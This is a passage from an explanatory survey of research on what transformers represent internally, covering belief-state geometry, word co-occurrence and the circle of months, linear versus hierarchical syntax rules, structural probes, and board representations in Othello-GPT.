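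The best evidence for the theory is a case in which it predicts failure, which a mere redescription of the activations would give no reason to expect. If a machine usually switches state at every step, an x one step back is evidence for one state and an x two steps back is evidence for the other. The corrections must then alternate in sign, but attention weights can't be negative, so a transformer with a single attention head should do poorly. The single-head model did predict less well, and it captured only part of the belief geometry. With two heads, the model used one for the positive corrections and the other for the negative ones.

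### Many hidden variables at once

Ordinary text depends on many variables, such as the topic, the speaker and the tense. A joint belief state assigns a probability to every combination of their values. For 20 independent variables with three values each, that takes 3²⁰ − 1 dimensions, or about 3.5 billion, while tracking each variable separately takes 40.

Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, tested whether a transformer learns a joint or a factored representation. They ran five small processes and merged their outputs into single tokens, so that a token such as "347" stood for one symbol from each process. Nothing in the data marked this division. A joint representation would vary in 242 dimensions and a factored one in 10. After training, 11 dimensions held 95% of the variation in the activations, and each process had its own roughly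 two-dimensional subspace, nearly at right angles to the others. Larger models with room for all 242 dimensions gave similar results. The embeddings, which the model looks up before any attention, already split the tokens into their component symbols.

A further experiment replaced some tokens with random ones, which made factoring less accurate. A predictor has no way to identify the genuine tokens, so its beliefs about the five processes become interdependent, and tracking them separately loses useful information. The transformers' activations still collapsed to about 10 dimensions within a few hundred training steps. They stayed near 10 when there was little noise, but with more noise they later spread into extra dimensions, and the transformers recovered the lost accuracy.

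This suggests that the network is biased toward representing the processes separately, though the output layer may be part of the reason. When the processes are independent, the log-probability of a merged token is the sum of the log-probabilities of its parts, which is easy to compute from separate subspaces. Each process's belief state also corresponded one-to-one with the probabilities of its next symbol, so the experiment shows how the network organises predictive information. The three-bit task remains better evidence that the network keeps more information than it needs to predict the next token.

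Training text also comes from many sources. The words "Do not make" could open an instruction manual or an angry forum post, and a predictor has to infer which one it is. In the simplest case, someone secretly picks one of two coins and keeps flipping it. If coin A lands heads 70% of the time and coin B 40%, three heads in a row raise the probability of A from 0.50 to 0.84. Ray, Riechers and Shai replaced the coins with two versions of Mess3. The belief state then has two levels, a probability for each source and a distribution over the hidden states within each source. Multiplying each distribution by its source's probability makes that source's fractal grow as evidence for the source builds up and shrink toward a point as the evidence turns against it.

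This geometry appeared in a transformer's activations. A linear map recovered the belief states on new texts with an R² of about 0.985. The same procedure on an untrained network gave about 0.45, presumably because even random weights pass on some information about recent tokens. The belief states varied in five dimensions, while the next-token probabilities varied in only two.

The theory also predicts that a model trained on flips of many different coins can get worse at predicting a fair coin before it gets better, even if it reasons perfectly. Simplex, the research organisation behind much of this work, describes models trained on flips from 29 coins, whose chances of heads run evenly from 1/30 to 29/30. Suppose such a model now sees flips of a fair coin. Before the first flip, the best guess for the chance of heads is 0.5, which is correct. One head moves the ideal prediction to about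 0.66, and later flips tend to bring it back towards 0.5. Simplex reports that trained networks did the same.

### A circle of months from pairs of words

The co-occurrence theory concerns a different kind of structure, the geometry of a language model's vectors for related words. The vectors for the twelve months form a circle in calendar order, those for years form a long curve, and linear probes can recover the latitude and longitude of cities. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) shows that all three patterns can come from how often pairs of words appear together, so the patterns alone don't establish that the model has built a calendar, a timeline or a map.

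Let Pᵢ be the frequency of word i, and let Pᵢⱼ be the frequency with which words i and j occur near each other. Their starting point is a normalised co-occurrence matrix:

Mᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / [½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ)]

The entry is zero if two words appear together as often as they would by chance, positive if more often, and negative if less often. For a pair that appears together twice as often as chance, it is 0.67. Earlier work had shown that simple word-embedding models such as word2vec, which learn one fixed vector per word from these pairs, encode the main eigenvectors of this matrix. (An eigenvector is a vector that the matrix only rescales.) Anyone who knows the matrix can therefore calculate the embeddings.

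The key assumption is translation symmetry, meaning that Mᵢⱼ depends only on the distance between i and j. January and February, for example, should appear together about as often, relative to chance, as November and December do. With the months numbered 0 to 11, C(d) is the entry for two months that are d apart. Each row of the matrix is then the row above it shifted by one place, with the last entry wrapping round to the front, which makes it a circulant matrix.

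Waves are eigenvectors of any such matrix. To see why, multiply it by a cosine wave that completes k cycles a year, whose value at month j is cos(2πkj/12). The result at month i is the sum over d of

C(d) · cos(2πk(i + d)/12)

The cosine addition formula splits each term into C(d) · cos(2πki/12) · cos(2πkd/12) minus C(d) · sin(2πki/12) · sin(2πkd/12). The sine parts cancel when summed over d, because C is the same d months ahead as d months back. This leaves the original wave, cos(2πki/12), multiplied by a constant λₖ, the sum over d of C(d) · cos(2πkd/12).

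A sine wave gives the same constant, so the waves come in pairs of equal strength. Up to an overall scale, the pair with one cycle a year gives month i the coordinates

√λ₁ · (cos(2πi/12), sin(2πi/12))

These are twelve points on a circle, 30 degrees apart. When co-occurrence falls off smoothly from neighbouring months to distant ones, this slow wave is the strongest, so the circle appears in the first two principal components, the directions along which the vectors vary most. Faster waves add smaller ripples in other dimensions.

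Years don't wrap round, so their curve has two ends, but slow waves dominate it too. Karkada and colleagues found that for both months and years, co-occurrence falls off roughly exponentially with distance. A wave of frequency k then has an amplitude proportional to √(2σ/(1 + σ²k²)), which drops as k rises. A larger σ means a slower fall-off in co-occurrence. The waves also explain why linear probes can read maps from activations, because a weighted sum of waves can approximate a date or a longitude, and a linear probe essentially takes a weighted sum. Karkada and colleagues proved that, with r components, some linear probe achieves a squared error that falls roughly as r^(−1/D), where D is 1 for a timeline and 2 for a map.

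The predictions matched word embeddings trained on Wikipedia, which have no layers, attention or access to context. They also matched much of the geometry inside large language models, although the theorem covers only the embeddings.

### Taking the month pairs away

Karkada and colleagues tested whether the circle depends on co-occurrences between different months by removing all of them from the Wikipedia matrix for 25,000 words. In the 1,000-dimensional embeddings they then computed, the months still formed a circle in the right order (leaving out "May", which is also a common verb). The embeddings also closely reproduced the deleted entries.

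The explanation is that many other words are seasonal. "Ski" appears near "December" more than near "August", and "beach" does the opposite. Suppose the time of year t affects how likely every such word is, and word i has its own peak season tᵢ:

P(i | t) = P(i) · [1 + g(t − tᵢ)]

Here g is a bump that is highest at zero. If words depend on each other only through the season, averaging over the year gives

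P(i, j) = P(i) · P(j) · [1 + K(tᵢ − tⱼ)]

where K depends only on the gap between the two peaks. The symmetry now follows from a hidden variable instead of being an assumption. The strength of the seasonal waves grows with the number of seasonal words, while there are only 144 month-by-month entries to delete. With enough seasonal words, the deletion hardly matters. In a further test, a handful of strongly seasonal words was enough to put the months back in order, whereas the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were no help.

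Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026), in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, extended the theorem beyond calendars to any set of words whose statistics stay the same under a group of transformations, such as rotations or reflections. In Bach's chorales, for example, the co-occurrence of two chords stays roughly the same when both are inverted or shifted in pitch by the same amount. This symmetry accounts for 82% of the variation in the chord co-occurrence matrix. Given this symmetry, the theory predicts that the chord embeddings lie on the circle of fifths, a standard diagram in music theory, and the actual embeddings match that prediction almost exactly.

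Storan and colleagues also studied the night sky. Other researchers had found that language models place 188 stars and constellations on a sphere. Storan and colleagues predicted that the activations should also contain finer wave patterns, similar to the months' faster waves but on a sphere, and they found these in five of seven models. They also found a weaker version of the sphere in pair counts from four astronomy books. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match with the true positions, the books scored 0.55 and one large model scored 0.92, while the books averaged 0.22 when the objects were randomly relabelled. However, they picked those four from 24 books because the pair counts already correlated with true positions in the sky, so the result shows that such statistics exist in some writing, but not that they are common. They also acknowledge that many families of words will have no such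 symmetry.

### What an orderly map is evidence for

An accurate map in a model's activations is therefore weak evidence that the model does anything sophisticated with a text, because a table of word pairs can produce such a map. Li and colleagues count a world model as learned only if no comparably simple function can compute it from the input. Looking up a fixed vector for "Paris" and taking a weighted sum is about as simple as a function can be. The strong word-statistics account is consistent with the calendar, the timeline and the atlas.

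Defenders of structured representations can reasonably reply that the statistics have this shape because the world does. People write about skiing in December because it is winter, and the model recovers the cycle of the seasons from its effects on the use of many different words. Karkada and colleagues themselves explain that a hidden variable generates the co-occurrence counts, so calling the result "only co-occurrence" leaves out the reason the counts are so orderly.

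Both points can be right, because a circle of months and a belief state carry different information. The place of "March" on the circle is a general fact about March, and a word embedding gives it the same place in every sentence. A belief state is about one particular text. It changes when an early token changes, even if the last token stays the same, as with "x x" and "y x", so one fixed vector per word can't represent it. Karkada and colleagues report a small example of context affecting the circle of months in a language model. When the prompt makes clear that "May" is a month, the circle becomes rounder from layer to layer, which their theory doesn't explain.

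Tracking the whole context can also take surprisingly little computation. *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) describes small transformers trained on the moves of a walker that goes left, right, up or down on a grid and must reach a set endpoint after 20 steps. The models saw up to eight moves. The best prediction depends only on where the walker is and how many steps remain, so the order of the earlier moves doesn't matter. Just after the first attention layer, the activations were almost entirely a linear function of three numbers (R² between 0.86 and 0.99): the average horizontal movement per step, the average vertical movement per step and the logarithm of the number of steps taken. Much the same representation appeared whether the walker had one possible endpoint, two possible endpoints or obstacles in its way. Later layers turned it into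 next-move probabilities for each version of the task.

The attention head gives roughly equal weight to every earlier move. The vectors for left and right are opposites, as are those for up and down, so the average of all the moves is the walker's position divided by the number of steps. This uses the whole history, which a short n-gram table can't do. But anyone could get the same position by subtracting lefts from rights and downs from ups, so this world model would hardly count as learned by Li and colleagues' definition.

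The grid walkers also show that the shape of a representation depends on the architecture. At three positions between the obstacles, the walker can only go up or down, with the same probabilities at each, but its later options differ. The transformers represented these positions differently, although predicting the next move didn't require it. Recurrent networks predicted equally well, and probes could read the position from their activations too, but these networks mixed it with other information instead of holding it in a separate stage. So a network can encode the position even if a plot of its activations shows no map.

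### From known processes to ordinary text

Most tests of belief states use toy processes because researchers need to know the process to calculate the correct belief states, and nobody can write down the hidden Markov model behind English. Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, instead added a known hidden variable to ordinary text. A language model with about two billion parameters wrote the text while Jerpelea shifted its activations in one of eight unrelated directions at each token. The direction stayed the same 95% of the time and otherwise moved to a neighbour on a ring. Jerpelea then trained a transformer with 110 million parameters on this text.

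A linear map recovered the correct belief states from this model's activations with an R² of 0.49. The readout identified the current direction correctly 58% of the time, compared with 76% for an ideal observer that knew exactly how the text was generated. A control model was trained on text in which the direction could switch to any of the other seven, not just to a neighbour. Its R² on the same test documents was 0.41, so most of the 0.49 reflects recognising the current direction from the words. The difference of 0.08 is better evidence of belief updating, because only the first model had learned which directions could follow which. The two models did equally well before the first switch in a document, where that knowledge doesn't help.

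Jerpelea also averaged the activations for each of the eight directions, and the averages formed a neat ring. But just after a switch, the activations still carry traces of the previous direction, which is always a neighbour, so averaging alone could produce the ring. When Jerpelea used only the text before the first switch, only a fainter ring remained. It accounted for 38% of the variation among the averages, and the true order fitted better than any of the other 2,519 possible orders. Jerpelea takes this as a sign that the way a hidden variable changes over time shapes how a model arranges that variable's values. Pair counts could also explain the fainter ring, since words that neighbouring directions favour will tend to appear near each other in the training text.

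There is less evidence from text without a planted variable. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) searches for belief geometries using sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many directions, only a few of them active at once. A group of directions can form a triangle because each direction covers a different range of contexts, even if the group doesn't encode a mixture of beliefs. Only one group passed both a prediction test and an intervention test, and the paper presents the findings as preliminary.

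Shai and colleagues note that any collection of token sequences fits some hidden Markov model, if one allows infinitely many states. This generality has a drawback, as it does in the proof that every language model is a Markov chain, because the claim that a model tracks belief states is testable only once someone has specified the states. For natural language, the full belief state would also have more dimensions than the residual stream, so a model would have to compress it. The theory doesn't yet specify which information the model would lose.

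Even on toy data, the ideal predictor is only an approximate guide to a transformer's activations. Farrugia-Roberts (2026), in *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling*, trained 16 small transformers on Mess3 for 10 million steps each. The models' predictions and their encoding of the belief states improved smoothly together. But in a single run of 100 million steps, the error in the encoding stopped falling, rose, and then began to level off. A transformer of finite size can't compute these belief states exactly, and Farrugia-Roberts suggests that the network was settling on a nearby representation that it could compute.

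## Word-order rules versus sentence-structure rules

In English, a rule based on word order and a rule based on how words group into phrases and clauses can agree on simple sentences but disagree on more complicated ones. Researchers can therefore train a model on examples that fit both rules and then test which one it follows when they conflict.

### One sentence, two rules

English speakers turn "The newts do see my yak" into a question by moving the auxiliary verb "do" to the front: "Do the newts see my yak?" A learner could infer that the first auxiliary moves (the linear rule) or that the main clause's auxiliary moves (the hierarchical rule). "The newts do see my yak who does fly" doesn't show which rule is right, because "do" is both the first auxiliary and the main clause's auxiliary.

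In *Does syntax need to grow on trees?*, McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2020) used sentences like "Your zebras that don't dance do chuckle", which the two rules turn into different questions. The linear rule moves the first auxiliary, "don't", to the front, giving "Don't your zebras that dance do chuckle?" The hierarchical rule moves the main verb's auxiliary, "do", giving "Do your zebras that don't dance chuckle?" Applying the hierarchical rule requires recognizing that "that don't dance" is a relative clause inside the subject and that "chuckle" is the main verb.

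Every question in the models' training data fitted both rules. Sentences like the one about the zebras did appear, but only with an instruction to copy them unchanged. On the test sentences, the first word of a model's question showed which rule it had followed. The linguist Noam Chomsky made this construction famous by arguing that humans must have an innate bias toward the hierarchical rule, because all children learn it despite rarely hearing examples that separate the two rules.

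A companion task asks for the present tense of "My zebra by the yaks swam". The correct verb is "swims", which agrees with the subject, "zebra". A rule that makes the verb agree with the nearest noun, "yaks", gives "swim". This rule resembles an n-gram rule because it relies on recent words. The first-auxiliary rule can reach back to the start of a sentence, but it ignores how the words group together.

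### Early failures

McCoy, Frank and Linzen tested recurrent networks, training each design 100 times. A few designs favoured the hierarchical rule for questions, and one of them moved the main auxiliary in 78% of cases. But on the agreement task, the same designs almost always made the verb agree with the nearest noun. The only design that did well on both tasks (99% and 94%) had connections that followed each sentence's correct parse tree, a diagram of how its words group together. The researchers concluded that human-like generalisation may require tree structure in the network itself.

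Transformers initially did even worse. In *Transformers Generalize Linearly*, Petty and Frank (2021) reported that a typical transformer moved the main auxiliary in 0.03% of the test questions. Their transformers also tended to take "The boy by the king sees himself" to mean that the boy sees the king, the noun nearest to the verb. On an earlier toy task, however, *What they do when in doubt* (2020) had found that 69% of transformer runs settled on a hierarchical rule and none on a linear one.

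### Training long past the plateau

Petty and Frank had stopped training early, based on accuracy on familiar kinds of sentence. In *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers*, Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2023) trained for 300,000 steps. When early stopping would have ended training, average accuracy on the test sentences was below 40% for questions and below 50% for agreement. With the longer training it reached about 80%, and several runs came close to 100%. They called this late improvement structural grokking, after "grokking", in which a network starts to generalise long after it has fitted its training data.

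Depth also affected which rule the models learned. Murty and colleagues trained models with 2 to 10 layers, and those of intermediate depth learned the hierarchical rule most often. The shallowest and deepest models rarely or never did. Shallow depth may explain some of the earlier failures, since Petty and Frank's transformers had only three layers.

### Predicting the whole sentence

The two studies also differed in what they trained the models to predict. *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees* (Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues, 2024) compared five training objectives on up to five tasks, including questions in English and German, agreement, and turning active sentences into passive ones. In language modelling, the model predicted every token of both the original sentence and the question. In sequence-to-sequence training, which Petty and Frank had used, it received the original sentence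 and predicted only the question.

Language modelling was the only objective that led to high accuracy on every task. Models trained with it averaged about 75% on English questions, and some runs reached 100%. Sequence-to-sequence training did well on agreement but much worse on the other tasks. A recurrent network also learned the hierarchical question rule with language modelling but not with the other objective, so the effect isn't specific to transformers.

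The most informative comparison used the same kind of transformer and the same attention pattern as language modelling, but counted errors only on the output sentence. With this method, Ahuja and colleagues' best average on English questions was 60%, from a 12-layer model. In some settings, however, the method matched language modelling on German questions and passives, so predicting the input isn't always necessary.

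Predicting the input may help because the input contains evidence about structure. In McCoy, Frank and Linzen's example, "My walrus by the yaks does read", "does" has to agree with "walrus" even though "yaks" is closer. Working out which noun is the subject therefore helps a model predict the sentence, whereas a model that only has to transform the sentence can copy "does" from the input.

The linear rule can remain in a model that mostly follows the hierarchical one. Ahuja and colleagues took a model partway through training, when it got 30% of the test questions right, and searched for attention heads to switch off. Switching off one set left a network that scored 100% on the test questions, while switching off another left one that scored 0% on them but still 100% on questions like those in training, as a model using the linear rule would. The searches used some test examples to choose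 the heads, but the same procedure found neither network in transformers with random weights. The researchers could find both networks for most of training. When they trained a model on data that included 10,000 added questions that fit only the hierarchical rule, they could no longer find the linear network.

### Why the hierarchical rule can be simpler

The linear rule takes fewer words to state, so it may seem surprising that training would ever favour the other one. Ahuja and colleagues suggest that what counts is the simplicity of a description of whole sentences. They compared grammars using Bayes' rule:

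log p(grammar | data) = log p(data | grammar) + log p(grammar) + a constant

The first term on the right measures how well the grammar fits the data. The second measures simplicity, because they gave grammars with fewer symbols and rules a higher prior probability. Their hierarchical grammar was a context-free grammar, which builds sentences from phrases that can contain other phrases. It can describe a noun with a relative clause once and reuse the description for subjects and objects. The linear grammar builds sentences one word at a time from left to right, so it needs separate rules for each. For a set of 120 sentence types, the hierarchical grammar had 38 rules and the linear one had 63.

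The table gives their log-probabilities, leaving out the constant. Numbers closer to zero are better.

| Grammar | Simplicity, 120 types | Fit, 120 types | Total, 120 types | Total, 12 types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | −367 | −639 | −1006 | −203 |
| Linear | −619 | −616 | −1235 | −220 |
| List of memorised sentence types | −4567 | −574 | −5141 | −311 |
| Any kind of word may follow any other | −58 | −2297 | −2355 | −172 |

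With 120 sentence types, the hierarchical grammar fits slightly worse than the linear one but ranks higher because it is much simpler. With 12 types, the crude grammar in the last row ranks highest, and it favours neither agreement rule. Transformers' choices matched these rankings. Those trained on the 120 types chose the verb that agreed with the subject nearly 100% of the time, and those trained on the 12 types did so about 50% of the time.

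A model that always made verbs agree with the first noun would also get a perfect score on the main verb. To rule this out, Ahuja and colleagues checked every verb in the test sentences, and the transformers did much better than the 33% this shortcut would achieve. The match between grammars and transformers is still only a correlation across two datasets, and it doesn't show that the models contain a grammar. But it does remove one reason to expect models trained on next-token prediction to learn only word-order rules, the assumption that such rules are always simpler.

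### Which sentences the model sees

Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, kept the question examples the same and changed only the sentences that the model had to copy. Models strongly favoured the hierarchical rule when all of the copied sentences had a relative clause between the subject and its verb, a construction linguists call centre embedding. Without any such sentences, models failed to learn the rule in all 50 training runs. In simpler sentences the verb comes right after its subject, so a bigram model can usually get the agreement right. Centre embedding separates the two by a varying number of words.

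Training on mixtures of the two kinds of sentence was often unstable. Accuracy on familiar sentences stayed perfect, while accuracy on the test questions swung up and down. The runs that stabilised ended with test accuracy of either 0% or 100%, and the same mixture could lead to either result depending on the random starting point. Qin and colleagues attribute structural grokking to competition between the two rules, since models that saw only one kind of sentence learned the corresponding rule without a long delay.

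The variety of sentence structures in the copying examples also mattered. With fewer than five structures, models applied the hierarchical rule to those they had seen but not to new ones. Training was unstable with 5 to 20, and with 50 or more the models reliably learned the general rule.

Evidence is mixed on whether pretraining on ordinary text gives transformers a hierarchical bias. According to Ahuja and colleagues, Aaron Mueller and Tal Linzen found in 2023 that pretraining on either Wikipedia or child-directed speech produced this bias, and that child-directed speech did so with far less text. But *How poor is the stimulus?* (2023) found that next-word training on child-directed speech before question training made transformers less likely to follow the hierarchical rule. *Tree Transformers are an Ineffective Model of Syntactic Constituency* (Ginn, 2024) likewise found that pretraining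 doesn't necessarily provide the bias when the task is to spot agreement errors. Ahuja and colleagues also cite tests that gave already trained language models the task in a prompt. Performance varied widely, and models trained on computer code generalised better.

Transformers can learn different rules from the same training data. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers to judge strings of brackets. A model could get every training example right either by checking that the brackets nested properly, as in "(())", or by checking only that there were equal numbers of each kind. The test strings, such as "())(", had equal numbers but bad nesting. One-layer models never learned to check the nesting. Two- and three-layer models sometimes checked it and sometimes counted, depending on the training settings and the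 random starting point. These models were classifiers, but 79 language models trained on question formation also split between the linear and hierarchical rules.

Next-token training can therefore produce a rule based on sentence structure, even when no training example directly distinguishes that rule from one based on word order. This counts against the strong word-statistics account. But such training can also produce a word-order rule, depending on the training sentences, how long the model is trained and how large it is. Most of these transformers had fewer than 20 million parameters and vocabularies of fewer than 100 words, so the results show what next-token training can produce but provide little evidence about how often a large model relies on either rule.

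### Parse trees in the activations

A model that follows a hierarchical rule might represent the parse tree in its activations. In 2019 John Hewitt and Christopher Manning introduced the structural probe to look for such a tree. The probe uses dependency trees, which link each word to the word it depends on. In "The dog near the cats barks", one common scheme links "cats" to "near", "near" to "dog" and "dog" to "barks". "Cats" and "barks" are adjacent in the sentence but three links apart in the tree.

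Let hᵤ and hᵥ be the activations for words u and v. The probe is a matrix B for which, as closely as possible,

‖B(hᵤ − hᵥ)‖² = number of links between u and v in the tree

Geometry explains why the distance is squared. If every link were a step of length one at right angles to all the other links, words three links apart would be √3 apart in space by Pythagoras' theorem, and the squared distance would be three. Researchers fit B to sentences with known trees, then apply it to new sentences. They predict each new sentence's tree by joining up its words so that the total distance is as short as possible.

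Hewitt and Manning recovered many of the correct links from BERT, an early transformer that fills in missing words using the text on both sides. Artificial languages allow a related test in which the grammar, and so the correct tree, is known exactly. Ahuja and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li found that transformers trained on text from a context-free grammar learned that grammar internally.

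More recent studies test larger models and examine where the probe fails. *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues, 2025) applied it to two language models with 7 billion parameters, Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B, and to a large version of BERT. The probe did far better than linking nearby words. Its performance depended little on how predictable the words were, which is hard to explain if the probe is picking up familiar word combinations.

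But when three words separated the subject from its verb, as in "The mouse quickly and silently moves", the probe's accuracy on that link fell by 40 percentage points. In sentences like "The keys to the cabinet are big", an extended version of the probe often linked the verb to "cabinet" as well as to "keys". Such sentences distinguish agreement with the subject from agreement with the nearest noun, so the probe is least reliable where the two accounts differ most. Diego-Simón and colleagues point out that the probe itself may be at fault. Most links in its training data join neighbouring words, and if the model stores the tree along curved surfaces, the probe's linear map would distort it.

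In *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance*, Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) scored 42 grammatical relations separately in models with up to 6 billion parameters. For BERT, three properties of a relation accounted for 74% of the variation in how often the probe recovered it: the average distance between the two words, how much that distance varied, and how diverse the relation's head words were. (The head is the word the other depends on, such as the verb in a subject–verb link.) Results for the other models were similar.

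If a model represented "subject of" fully abstractly, the choice of verb shouldn't matter. Vigneaux and colleagues therefore interpret the effect of diversity as a sign of limited abstraction, though it could also mean that one linear map has trouble fitting many different words. They also examined a model trained on sentences with scrambled word order. Recovery dropped for some of the relations that had been easiest to read, and they suggest that models may learn these more formulaic relations by detecting n-grams. The probe can also pick up finer distinctions from linguistic theory, but in *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* (2026), these distinctions changed the measured distances by only about 5% to 20%.

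None of these probing studies shows that a model uses the tree, and a probe can succeed for other reasons that need separate controls to rule out. Murty and colleagues approximated each of their transformers' computations with a tree. Over training, these trees came to resemble the correct parses, even in models that never learned the hierarchical rule. The computations were most tree-like in models of the depth that generalised best, so the degree of structure may matter more than its presence.

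In their bracket models, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues found a similar gap between representing structure and using it. Some attention heads distinguished positions where the nesting had gone wrong from positions where it hadn't. Models with heads that did this on familiar strings usually applied the nesting rule to the new ones. Yet disabling these heads showed that some types had made the models less likely to follow the rule. In the question-formation models, disabling the heads that predicted the hierarchical rule did not change the models' choices on the test sentences.

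## Transformers trained on board games and street maps

Board games make it easier to test whether a transformer uses the structure that probes find in its activations. The rules determine the position after any sequence of moves, and the position determines which moves are legal. For ordinary sentences, nobody can list exactly which continuations a given structure allows. A transformer that receives only the moves never sees the board, so it must have learned any representation of the board during training. Researchers can change that representation and check whether the model's next moves are legal in the new position.

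### A game as a list of moves

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each new disc must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between itself and another disc of the same colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. For example, Black can open with E3, which turns the white disc on E4 black. A disc can change colour many times after a player has placed it, but its square appears in the list of moves only once, so the last few moves are a poor guide to what is on the board.

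In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer called Othello-GPT on lists of Othello moves. Its vocabulary has 60 tokens, one for each square that is empty at the start of the game. The embeddings began as random numbers, so they did not initially encode that B4 is next to C4. The main version learned from 20 million games of random legal moves. On new games, its top choice for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training.

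The model can't simply have memorised games. Othello has four possible opening moves, and Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained another model without the games that begin with C5, a quarter of the total. Its top choice of move was illegal only 0.02% of the time on games it had not seen in training.

### Reading the board and changing it

Li, Hopkins and colleagues then trained probes to predict from the activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong more than 20% of the time, only slightly less often than on an untrained network. Probes with a hidden layer, which can compute non-linear functions, had error rates as low as 1.7%.

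This did not convince Mitchell, because a powerful enough probe could work out the board for itself from a compressed record of the moves. The untrained network partly answers her objection. Its activations also carry some information about the moves, yet the same kind of probe was wrong about 26% of the time there. (A stricter comparison would use a probe that receives only the moves.)

Editing the activations gives better evidence. Li, Hopkins and colleagues picked a square and adjusted the activations at the latest move until the probe's output for that square changed. They had to repeat the edit at each later layer, because the next layer tended to restore the original disc from unedited activations. Then they compared the model's predictions with the legal moves on the changed board. If that board had five legal moves, the error count was the number of illegal moves among the model's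 top five predictions plus the number of legal moves missing from them.

The edit reduced the average number of such errors in the predictions from 2.68 to 0.12. It worked just as well on boards that no legal game can produce, where the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The model can't have learned continuations for those boards from its training games. Othello-GPT's moves fitted the edited board, whereas the strong word-statistics account predicts that such an edit would either change nothing or damage the output.

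The linear probes had failed because they were trained to report each disc's colour. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, instead trained linear probes to report whether each disc belonged to the current player or the opponent, and accuracy rose from about 75% to 99.5%. Suppose the model stores the current player's discs as +1 and the opponent's as −1. Then +1 means black on Black's turns and white on White's turns, so no single direction stands for "black" throughout a game. A linear probe for colour therefore fails, while a non-linear probe can succeed by combining ownership with whose turn it is. Storing ownership is also more useful to the model, because the same legality rule then works for both players.

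Nanda and colleagues changed a disc's owner in the model's representation of the board by adding a multiple of the relevant probe direction to the activations at each layer. This cut the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10. Erasing a disc by adding the "empty" direction cut the average from 2.73 to 0.02. Mitchell reports that this work changed her mind, especially after she and her collaborators tried and failed to disprove it.

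They also traced how the model computes which squares are empty. A square stops being empty when someone plays on it, so the model needs only the list of past moves. Attention heads in the first layer pass this information along, and a probe applied right after them separates empty from occupied squares with 98.9% accuracy. Some heads attend only to the current player's moves and others only to the opponent's, which fits the ownership code.

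Much of the rest of the board can also be decoded from early layers. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, found that linear probes for ownership were already 90.8% accurate at the first layer, and that such probes worked even on an Othello-GPT with only one layer. If one layer is enough to get most squares right, much of the board must be a fairly simple function of the moves, so the edits are stronger evidence than the probes' accuracy.

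### Seven other models

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven kinds of language model on the same games, including versions of Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen2.5 with about 7 billion parameters. With the full set of random games, every model's top choice was illegal less than 0.1% of the time. When the models had to produce two moves in a row, the error rate rose to between 2.8% and 6.2%, far more than the sum of two one-move error rates.

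They also looked for a linear map from one model's activations to another's. After this mapping, the activations had average similarities of 69% to 97%, where 100% means they point in the same direction. Yuan and Søgaard consider this much stronger evidence for a board representation than the earlier studies provided. But the models they compared had learned from only 20,000 games, and at that stage, those trained on random games still chose illegal moves 24% to 38% of the time. The models also received identical move lists, which could make their activations similar even if none of them represented the board. The study shows that many models can learn to play legally, but it adds little about how they do it because it includes no edits like those on Othello-GPT.

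### One board or many local rules?

The main objection to the Othello results is that Othello-GPT computes the board using many separate rules, each covering a small part of it. Mitchell reports that a group of student researchers reached this conclusion in 2024. One neuron, for example, applies the rule "if A4 was just played and B4 and C4 are occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 now belong to the opponent". Any one rule can be wrong, and some contradict each other, but their combined effect is nearly always right. Mitchell compares this to Ptolemy's epicycles, a cumbersome model of the planets that still gave mostly accurate predictions. She doubts that such a collection of rules could adapt to a ten-by-ten board.

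In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) measured how common such neurons are. To predict the activity of each feed-forward neuron, they fitted a decision tree, which is a short series of yes-or-no questions about the board. In the layer they call layer 5, the trees accounted for more than 70% of the variation in activity for 913 of the 2,048 neurons. Many of these neurons respond to a pattern that makes a particular move legal, such as an empty square with an opposing disc next to it and one of the player's own discs beyond that.

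To check that the model uses these neurons, Singh and colleagues chose two patterns for each square that each make a move there legal, one along a diagonal and the other along a row or column. They switched off the neurons for one pattern and tested positions where only that pattern made the move legal. Outside the central 16 squares, the move's probability fell by more than 90% in 34% of cases, compared with 8% of cases in positions where only the other pattern applied. The neurons therefore do roughly what their trees describe, but in most cases something else in the model kept the move's probability from falling that far.

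The objection is largely correct about how the model works, but it supports the word-statistics account less than it seems to. The model's rules for picking out legal moves take as input the contents of squares, which the model has to compute from the whole game. Othello's legality rule is also local. A move is legal if at least one of the eight lines leading away from the square has the right pattern, so even a well-written Othello program would check one line at a time. A ten-by-ten board would not be a fair test either, because the model has no tokens for the extra squares. Still, the evidence suggests that the model learned many of its rules separately for different squares, whereas a person would apply one general rule everywhere.

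Singh and colleagues also tested whether the model has several representations of the board. After they removed the probe directions from the activations at one layer, newly trained linear probes did no better than guessing. Many rules therefore seem to contribute to a single linear representation of the board at that layer.

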